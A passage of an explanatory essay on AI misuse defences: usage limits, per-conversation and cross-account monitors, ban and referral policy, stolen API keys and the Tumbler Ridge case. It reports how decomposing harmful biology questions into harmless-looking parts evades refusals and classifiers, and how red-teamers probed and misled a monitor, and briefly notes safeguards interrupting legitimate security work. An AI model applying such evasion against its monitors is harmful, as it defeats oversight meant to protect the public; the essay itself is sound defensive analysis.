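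There is little direct evidence that limits reduce AI misuse. A convincing test would randomly assign different limits to similar accounts, then compare how much misuse followed, including on other services. AI companies are well placed to do the random assignment.

### Who bears the cost of tighter limits?

Alibaba's peak rate of 860 exchanges a day per account is about one every 100 seconds around the clock. Nobody types that much, but a programmer's AI agent or a small company's customer service system can exceed it. Suppose a service has a million legitimate accounts, and 2% of them need more than 500 requests on a given day. A cap of 500 would restrict 20,000 legitimate customers to cut Alibaba's 3,500 accounts to 1.75 million exchanges a day. Alibaba could then add accounts, while most of the legitimate customers would have to wait or pay more.

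Casual users lose something too. When xAI later put more of Grok's image and video tools behind a paywall, CTech collected social media complaints from free and paying users. One asked for the return of a free allowance of three to five videos a day. These complaints don't measure how much people lost. Restoring an allowance of that size might also leave room for misuse spread across many accounts, since Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day.

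Companies can set different limits for different accounts. A company could give a new, unverified account 20 requests a day and raise this to 1,000 after an identity check or a month of normal paid use. If it then closed a network of 5,000 trusted accounts, 5,000 new ones would supply at most 100,000 requests a day instead of 5 million. Legitimate heavy users would face one delay at the start. This seems clearly better than a uniform cap, at least against operations like Alibaba's that send many requests from each account. Moonshot's accounts would still have stayed under the lower limit.

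Giving trusted accounts higher limits also makes them more valuable to steal or fake. Anthropic said in February that fraudsters had most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, and that it had tightened verification for all three. Someone who steals an API key, the credential that connects a company's software to an AI model, gets whatever limits its owner had earned. In one of the cyber cases Anthropic reported in September, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

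## How is misuse detected across one account or many?

A usage limit treats every request alike, so it cannot tell a busy programmer from a busy criminal. Detection looks at what the requests are for. It usually works in four steps:

1. An automated classifier scores each exchange for how suspicious it looks.
2. The system accumulates those scores over an account's history.
3. It links accounts that seem to be working together.
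4. People review the most suspicious cases and decide what to do about them.

Companies add the later steps because the first often can't show what a user intends.

### Why one exchange is often not enough

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence of intent often lies in the combination of requests. It cites the case of a man who detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. One person died and seven were injured. The man had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A hobby shooter might ask all three questions. The paper also cites people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, just as honest applicants do.

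To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues built a set of 50 harmful biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them when asked directly. When the researchers broke the questions into parts that looked harmless, it answered 48.3% of the parts. Making the model refuse more of those parts would also block students and scientists who ask the same questions.

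Llama Guard, a separate open model made for this kind of classification, also had trouble. Its *AUC* was 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the separate parts. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. After training on examples of the same attacks, Llama Guard reached 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the parts.

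### Memory across one account's conversations

The simplest kind of stateful monitoring keeps a user's latest requests and judges them together. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when harmful requests were frequent but failed when they were rare, because newer requests pushed them out. They instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and showed them to a language model that judged the user as a whole.

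Suppose a user has made 400 requests, of which 10 belong to a harmful project. If the 10 are spread evenly, a window of the last 100 requests holds two or three of them. A list of the 30 most suspicious requests could hold all 10, provided the first classifier ranks them above most of the others. It can do this without high confidence that any single request is harmful.

The researchers tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The trained Llama Guard model's AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while the AUC of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A likely reason is that a collection of suspicious requests is more useful to a model that can work out how they fit together.

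An AUC of 0.86 still leaves a lot of errors, and false alarms rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history. But the harmless requests in this test came from questions about hazardous subjects, so they were probably harder to distinguish from harmful ones than ordinary traffic would be. The test also assumed the company could trace every request to one user, which it can't do if the user has several accounts.

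### Linking accounts by what they do

Companies can link accounts that share a payment method or send traffic in sync, as DeepSeek's accounts did. They can also link accounts by the content of their requests. For *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this as requests come in.

The system begins with an ordinary monitor that scores each request, along with the conversation so far, from 0 to 1. A second program turns the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for conversations with similar content. The system compares this list with the centres of existing groups of conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest groups, or starts a new group if none is close enough.

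Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from. A language model reads them together when a new request is suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or when the group has built up enough evidence from different sessions. The model then allows or refuses the request.

This method is fast enough for live use because it compares each new request with groups of earlier conversations, not with every conversation. If 100,000 conversations fell into 500 groups (invented figures), each request would need only 500 comparisons. The most computationally demanding step, in which a language model reads several conversations, happens rarely. Brown and colleagues therefore found negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic. At a service with a million requests a day, the other 1% would be 10,000 requests.

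The researchers tested the monitor on simulated traffic that mixed 50 attacks with records of harmless coding and web-browsing agents. In each attack, AI agents worked on hacking exercises through separate accounts. The traffic contained either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the researchers repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

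| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

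The monitor with memory across accounts does better in every comparison. In the last one, it catches the same share of attacks with fewer than half the false alarms. It also detects attacks about 30% earlier. On one measure with 100 times as much harmless traffic, detection took 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2. Part of that gain comes from catching more attacks, because the researchers counted a missed attack as if it had been detected only at its end.

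Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table shows that attacks get harder to catch, but it doesn't clearly show the narrowing advantage because its rows use different false alarm rates. At a false alarm rate near 2.5%, the monitor caught more than 80% of attacks in the lighter traffic. In the heavier traffic, it needed a rate of 4.30% to do about as well. A real service could easily have 10,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a hundred times the ratio in the heaviest test.

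At that scale, false alarms would also far outnumber correct refusals, as in the earlier example of a filter with a 1% false alarm rate. The monitor's false alarm rate might be lower for general use, because a request for a recipe looks less like hacking than a coding agent's work does. Even so, the monitor seems better suited to a small portion of traffic that other filters have already marked as risky than to all of a company's traffic. Brown and colleagues say it works best when the defender can first filter out much of the harmless traffic.

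Six testers who knew fully how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities and exposed two main weaknesses. The monitor sometimes scattered one attack over several neighbouring groups, which delayed review. It also kept ambiguous conversations too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers fixed the first by letting a request belong to several groups, and the second by removing duplicates and keeping only the strongest evidence.

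The monitor also unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary jailbreak attempts. Testers tended to reuse variants of the same attack, even after switching accounts, so each failed attempt gave the monitor more evidence against the next one. In 644 sessions, testers tried to mislead the language model that makes the final judgement, and the monitor caught 528 of those sessions (82%).

A jailbreak that takes hundreds of attempts to find is harder to develop if those attempts reveal the attacker. But someone who gets a working jailbreak from a friend has no such attempts to detect.

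Grouping by content has a limit, however. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a service that cannot link identities cannot achieve both strong protection and few false blocks from request histories alone.

### Does the alarm come at the right time?

A monitor can correctly flag a harmful conversation but do so at an unhelpful moment. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this in October with about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. For each harmful transcript, they marked a *harm window*, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal.

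At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email to collect people's passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt a user who had not yet done anything wrong, while one at message 71 would come too late to stop the data from being sent.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, allowing each to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. When harmful tasks were split into smaller requests, most configurations flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful transcripts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had the best timing, but even they raised their first alarm inside the harm window in only 33–50% of cases. In most of the other cases, the alarm came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm by themselves.

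These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm threshold for the timing test using the same transcripts they scored. When they set it using separate transcripts, the share of well-timed alarms fell by about 12 percentage points on average for one of the main models. In addition, a single AI model wrote all the agents' messages, so real conversations might differ.

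How much a badly timed alarm matters depends on what the company does with it. An early alarm that automatically stops the agent may cut off legitimate work, but one that goes to a reviewer who decides whether to close the account is often welcome.

Most of the monitors tested flagged 28–48% of transcripts in which the agent had immediately refused the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. That makes sense for a system that blocks actions, but a refused request for help with stealing passwords is still evidence about the person who made it, so an account-level system should probably keep a record of it.

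### 100 million accounts and 1,000 dangerous ones

The hardest problem for account-level detection is that dangerous users are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That false alarm rate is far lower than the monitors above achieved per conversation.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
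|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 100,899 | 99,899,101 |

The detector flags about 100,900 accounts, of which only 900 are dangerous, so a flagged account has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban about 111 harmless users for each dangerous one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one harmless account in 111,000.

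Human review helps, but it is expensive. At 10 minutes per account, reviewing 100,900 accounts would take about 16,800 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly eight people. A large company could afford that once a year. If the detector flagged that many new accounts every week, the company would need about 420 full-time reviewers.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they correctly confirm 95% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones. They would confirm 855 dangerous accounts and 1,000 harmless ones, so more than half of the confirmed cases would be wrong. The confirmed list would be far more accurate than the original, but it would still be a poor basis for reporting people to the police without further investigation.

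The arithmetic also shows why accumulating evidence helps. Before any flag, the odds that an account is dangerous are about 1 to 100,000. A flag is 900 times as likely for a dangerous account as for a harmless one (90% divided by 0.1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 111. If the company instead looks for five weaker signs, each ten times as common among dangerous accounts, an account with all five has its original odds multiplied by 10 five times, or by 100,000, which makes them about even.

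That calculation is right only if the signs are independent, and often they aren't. A vaccine researcher may show all five for the same innocent reason. A different kind of sign, such as a false name or a stolen card, is therefore stronger evidence of misuse than another suspicious question on the same subject.

Combining flags across a user's conversations badly puts more innocent users under suspicion. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations and its errors are independent, a user with 100 harmless conversations has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. A company with 100 million such users that acted on any single flag would wrongly suspect about 9.5 million of them.

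### Customers whose data the company does not keep

Detecting misuse across conversations requires a record of them. Some business customers have *zero data retention*, meaning the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content left out of them. Filters still check each of these customers' exchanges, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for them judge each interaction individually.

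Anthropic closed this gap for its most capable models in June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, businesses using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let the company keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Thirty days is short compared with some of the projects that worry developers most. In the uplift model's worked example, a misuser spends 20 weeks on an attack, so a 30-day record would cover about a fifth of that time. Anthropic keeps flagged material for longer, so an early flag could preserve the relevant history. A company could also keep an account's suspicion scores after deleting the conversations behind them, but the scores would be hard to check without the text.

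Many businesses objected, and both companies have since designed alternatives. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August. Its automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays in storage that the customer controls or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of an alert but not the conversations. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, and they receive the alerts.

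According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default in November, including for Fable 5.2. But eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready. Anthropic's live filters still check these customers' traffic, but it has no stored conversations to compare. Willing (2026) described the change as Anthropic backing away from its rule, but it is narrower than the headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests.

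Sending alerts to the customer works poorly if the customer is the one misusing the model. A bank would want to know that an employee was trying to develop a cyberweapon, but an alert to a front company would only warn it that someone had noticed the misuse. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible, and OpenAI's design reduces it further because OpenAI receives a signal too and can act on it. OpenAI also reserves the right to keep and review a particular customer's flagged content when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

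When customers hold the records, it may also be harder to spot one campaign spread across several customers. Brown and colleagues' monitor depends on sorting everyone's conversations into the same groups. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explained, when announcing their systems, whether they could group conversations this way across different customers' storage.

### Stolen keys

An API key identifies the customer who pays for it, not the person using it. When someone misuses a stolen key, the activity appears under the account of a legitimate business that may have passed an identity check and behaved well for years.

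Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic says they took the key during an intrusion at another organisation, then used it to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity platform, among other things. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign of attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

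Three weeks is a long time for a cyberattack. In another case from the same group, attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A detector that needed days of history could catch the later attacks but would be too late for the first.

Stolen keys are hard to spot partly because the misuse is mixed in with the owner's normal traffic. A company's key may carry requests from thousands of its own users, so a few hundred harmful ones barely change the account's average. Looking for a change from the account's usual behaviour is more useful. If a key that has been used only for questions about hotel bookings is then used to scan networks, that is suspicious even if each scan could be legitimate. Grouping requests by content could also help, because it can connect the thief's requests with similar ones made elsewhere.

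Both methods need records to compare, and Anthropic gives stolen credentials as one of its reasons for monitoring business traffic. When credentials are stolen, it makes sense to alert the customer, who is a victim and wants to know. The company can replace the stolen key without closing the account. If the misuser opened the account, the usual response is a ban, but the person may come back, which is a separate problem.

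### Is the loss of privacy worth it?

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that AI conversations may be among the most personally sensitive accounts people ever have. A system that records each person's most suspicious statements is a form of surveillance, and it detects misuse best when it covers everyone.

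In the base-rate example, if people review every flagged account, they will read the private conversations of 99,999 harmless users to find 900 dangerous ones. Security researchers, virologists and novelists who write about terrorism are more likely than other harmless users to come under review. Pramod and colleagues warn that their detection results are not evidence that such monitors are ready to control real traffic.

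AI companies reply that they can limit who sees the data. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the conversations it keeps under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. These limits protect against casual snooping, but they do less for a harmless user who triggers a flag, and stored conversations can still leak or end up in court.

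Keeping the records with the customer answers more of the objection, at least for businesses. But outsiders may find it hard to check that such a system works as promised. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia calls OpenAI's design entirely feasible but says the difficulty is verification. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Promises of zero retention therefore depend on what the system retains and who can read it.

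Some memory across conversations seems justified for the most capable models, because without it a company can miss the kind of misuse that its filters are least able to stop. The case is much weaker for models that add little to what a search engine provides. For any model, reducing false alarms would do more for privacy than most rules about access, because fewer harmless people would come under review. In the base-rate example, cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would spare about 90,000 harmless people from review.

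Customers who hold their own records also have to provide staff to investigate the remaining alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The large banks that helped Anthropic design its system already have security teams for this. A small software company may have nobody free to investigate, so a stolen key could stay in use for weeks after an alert.

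## What does banning an account achieve?

Detecting misuse helps only if someone acts on it, usually by closing the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans.

These figures do not show how accurate the bans were. Anthropic does not publish the number of wrongful bans or the number of legitimate accounts, which are both needed to calculate a false alarm rate. The 42,000 reversals include only the mistakes that a user appealed and a reviewer recognised. Some innocent users probably gave up or opened a new account. If all 11.4 million bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have been banned by mistake. That estimate is probably much too high, because innocent people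 have more reason to appeal, but the true number could be several times 42,000.

The mix of banned accounts also affects the percentage. Resellers have little reason to appeal when they lose one of their many fake accounts. If 10 million of the bans (an invented figure) were of resellers' accounts, the reversals would be 3% of the remaining bans, compared with 0.4% of all bans. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, so the total is not a count of dangerous users.

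The miss rate is even harder to determine, since it depends on the harmful accounts that Anthropic did not ban. A rise in bans could come from better detection, more misuse or a single reseller opening many accounts.

A company could measure wrongful bans with fairly little work. If a second team rechecked 1,000 bans chosen at random, it could estimate the share of mistakes to within a few percentage points. Random checks work badly for measuring how many dangerous users the company failed to ban, because such users are so rare. In the earlier example, with 1,000 dangerous accounts among 100 million, a random sample of 100,000 accounts would contain about one.

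### 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

Case records give a better idea of what a ban interrupts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the users had Claude help with malware, but only 54 used it for *lateral movement*, which means going deeper into a network after breaking in.

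The median user had applied Claude to 16 techniques, so many of these bans seem to have come rather late. However, the researchers chose accounts that had left enough detail to analyse, which would tend to leave out users Anthropic caught early.

Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the threat the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers say better detection may explain some of the rise, and that the scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether an attack would succeed.

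The scores are most useful for deciding which banned users to investigate further. Obvious warning signs, such as the number of techniques a user employs, turned out to be weak. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. It stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out most of an attack by itself. A company that investigated only the users with the most techniques could ban an account like this without investigating it further.

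The study doesn't report how many of the 832 users came back or whether they continued their attacks with other tools. It also covers only people who used Claude and got caught. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

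### The Tumbler Ridge case

A ban usually prevents harm only if the banned person stays off the service or someone else learns of the danger, and neither happened in the best-known case.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and closed it. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided not to. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

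OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not gone to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so (O'Leary, 2026). According to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, some employees had thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the police.

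Van Rootselaar also opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It is still unclear how much ChatGPT contributed to the attack. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a magazine report that the chatbot gave her advice about a home-made ammunition device.

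Nobody can say whether a referral in June would have prevented the killings. Associated Press reports that Van Rootselaar already had a history of mental health contacts with police. A warning might have prompted police to reassess the case, or they might have recorded it and taken no further action. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it "looks like" OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent the attack, according to The Canadian Press (2026).

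OpenAI has since changed its rule. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behaviour experts now help with difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to consider the danger imminent. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

Some of this change seems to have come before the attack, because O'Leary said OpenAI worked with the experts "several months ago". If so, rechecking old bans under the new criteria might have brought the account to police attention in time. Rechecking would be sensible whenever a company loosens its criteria, since it has already found the accounts and only has to read them again.

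### Back within days

The second case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. Such work can also help people develop vaccines. The application came from civilian researchers, but the work would have taken place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

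A reseller platform gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and notified the affected AI companies and government authorities.

The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partner companies that kept no records of the content. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results.

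Anthropic has evidence that the classifier blocked every exchange connected to the original requests, so as far as it can tell, Claude gave no help with the dangerous part of the work at that stage. The bans only caused an interruption of a few days. If the classifier had failed, they might have been much more valuable, but they would still have been too brief to do much about a leak that had already happened.

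Anthropic learned more from the operator's return, including that the platform had begun sending biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

### How much time does a ban cost a misuser?

In the uplift model, a ban adds to evasion cost. The amount depends on how long each account survives and how long it takes to get another. For example, if a misuser needs 3 days to return after each ban, every ban would add 3 days to a project that would take 10 weeks without interruptions.

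| Average life of an account | Time lost to bans | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 1 week | about 11 weeks |
| 10 days | about 3 weeks | about 13 weeks |
| 3 days | about 10 weeks | about 20 weeks |

Bans hardly matter if accounts last a month, but they double the length of the project if accounts last 3 days. In the earlier worked example, doubling the length was enough to remove five-sixths of the uplift. A company can get the same result by catching people sooner or by making it harder for them to return. If accounts lasted 30 days but each return took 30 days, the project would also take about 20 weeks.

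This assumes that a banned user can carry on where they stopped. Some will give up after the first ban, particularly if they were acting on impulse. Others need only one session, so even a strict ban comes too late.

Some bans come too late because the product no longer needs the banned account. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped the consultant's design work with Claude. But the platform stayed in operation because it ran on the customer's own computers with a local AI model.

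### Where do banned users go?

Some misusers carry on without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user's later status reports suggested the campaign went ahead anyway, as part of an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models it ran itself. Losing a ChatGPT account would be a small setback for an organisation like that.

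OpenAI learned this only because the user came back to ChatGPT to edit the reports. A company that bans someone often can no longer see what that person does next, which makes displacement hard to measure.

Forcing someone to switch models can still reduce harm if the new model is less capable. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September report used two of the company's weaker models because the safeguards on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and far less useful than a stronger model's would have been. The same applies to a banned user who switches to an open-weight model, though the benefit shrinks as those models improve.

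Evidence from social media also suggests that people are hard to keep out. After Australia barred children under 16 from having social media accounts, its regulator reported that a substantial number still had them, as Cheng noted for Reuters in June. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Cheng that a similar Canadian rule would push children towards smaller and riskier sites. Requests on 4chan grew after a large deepfake site closed, which is consistent with this prediction. We can't infer from either result how long a banned fraudster stays away, because children who want to see their friends' posts are not much like criminals.

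Closing a fraud network's advertising accounts may limit harm more than closing its AI accounts. OpenAI banned a network that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia and was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The network found its victims through paid advertisements on social media, and OpenAI thinks targeting these advertisements was an important reason for its reach. Without their AI accounts, the scammers could still write messages by hand or with another model, but without the advertisements they would have reached fewer people.

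### Checking customers before they get access

Customer verification can make bans last longer. A company may not recognise a banned customer who returns with a new email address, but if it has checked their identity document, it can refuse that identity next time. These checks also make access harder for legitimate users who lack suitable documents or have good reasons not to tell a chatbot company who they are.

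There is little evidence on how well account bans work for AI services. In the biology reseller case, the operator regained consumer subscriptions by using new identities, so any checks Anthropic had at that point did not stop them. A company could test its bans by hiring people to try to return after being banned, then measuring how often they succeed and how long it takes.

Knowing who someone is also doesn't show what they are doing. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and an identity check would have confirmed that. Knowing where they work is more informative, but judging people by their institution is imprecise. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning everyone at such an institution would mostly stop harmless work.

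A *trusted-access programme* goes further by giving sensitive capabilities only to users the company has approved. Everyone else gets a stricter filter. Anthropic argues for this approach by citing two cases in which researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The work could have led to painkillers or to poisons, and Anthropic's classifier let most of it through. It had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not to judge experts working on new molecules. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

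Suppose a company offers a model with weaker restrictions to biologists who pass its checks. In an example with invented numbers, 50,000 legitimate biologists and 20 dangerous users apply, and the checks admit 95% of the biologists and 10% of the dangerous users. The programme then has 47,500 legitimate members and 2 dangerous ones. Reviewing every member once, at 10 minutes each, would take about 7,900 hours, or a year's work for four people. The company could therefore watch the whole group closely, which would be impossible with 100 million accounts. But 2,500 legitimate biologists would lose access to tools they need, and the 2 dangerous users would have the less restricted model.

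Anthropic already runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend computer networks use its models for work that its filters might otherwise block. It is clearly needed, since Mishcon de Reya found in its own tests that Fable's safeguards interrupted security professionals during routine tasks. But Guru and colleagues, who describe the programme, do not say how many applicants it admits or how many of those later misuse the model. Until companies publish such figures, the main argument for trusted access is that the alternatives have weaknesses.

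The partner companies in the reseller case show another gap. Anthropic can check a business that buys access to Claude, but that business may serve thousands of people unknown to Anthropic. Verification would have to cover those customers too, at least for dangerous subjects.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Misusers often use several AI models, so a company that discovers a misuser can warn other AI companies. Anthropic says it did this in its weapons cases when it found that the people involved were also using other companies' services. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many accounts other companies closed after such warnings.

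In the reseller case, Anthropic warned the affected companies, but the platform's operator then sent more of its biology requests to other models. The other companies may have imposed some bans that the operator got around, or they may have judged the requests acceptable. A warning can't help when someone runs an open-weight model privately.

Sharing bans also spreads mistakes. If four other companies had automatically copied every ban that Anthropic later reversed, its 42,000 errors could have grown to as many as 210,000, and a user banned from all five services would have had to appeal five times. Companies could more safely share the evidence behind a ban and let each recipient check its own records before acting. That takes longer, so it works better against a slow research project than against a cyberattack in progress.

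### When should a company tell the police?

Reporting to outside authorities is already routine for child abuse material. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. About 84% came from software that compares uploaded files with known abuse images. Such a match is strong evidence and needs little interpretation.

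Violent talk is much harder to judge because novelists, gamers, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts can all write things that look alarming. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, and more serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It has not published how many referrals it makes or how many turn out to be justified.

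The right threshold for referring banned users to the police depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a company bans 2,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of the users will later attack people. Under a strict rule, the company refers 50 accounts, including one of the two attackers'. Under a looser rule, it refers 1,000, including both. If the police stop half of the attackers referred to them, the looser rule prevents one more attack every two years. But the company also refers about 950 more harmless people every year, or roughly 1,900 for each extra attack prevented. If the police stop only one attacker in ten, that number rises to about 9,500.

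It might be acceptable to make 1,900 needless inquiries to prevent an attack as deadly as Tumbler Ridge if most were records checks or phone calls. The same number of armed visits to people in distress would be much harder to justify, because some people could be hurt or killed. People might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then it could no longer direct them to help.

A wrongful ban does less damage to a person than a wrongful referral to the police, although losing an account can be serious for someone whose business depends on it. A company can also undo a ban, but not a frightening police visit. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a referral than for a ban. But a company should still consider whether a ban is enough, because a ban without a referral can leave a dangerous person free to continue while the company loses sight of them. When reviewers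 disagree about a threat to life, as they reportedly did over Tumbler Ridge, getting a quick opinion from an outside specialist would be a small burden compared with the harm from a wrongful referral or a missed one.

A company could also tell people other than the police. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress. In April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. Someone who knows the user can often tell a dark joke from a crisis, but these features only work if the user or a parent has already set them up.

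### What the courts and Canada's parliament may decide

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in the spring for not alerting the police. In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits, and Eby blamed OpenAI for them because it had left mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia filed its own suit in California later that month. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reported the province's complaint that the company would not hand over the conversations.

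By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss them all. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) sets out the main arguments. The plaintiffs say that two reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California can have a duty to protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn, and that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech.

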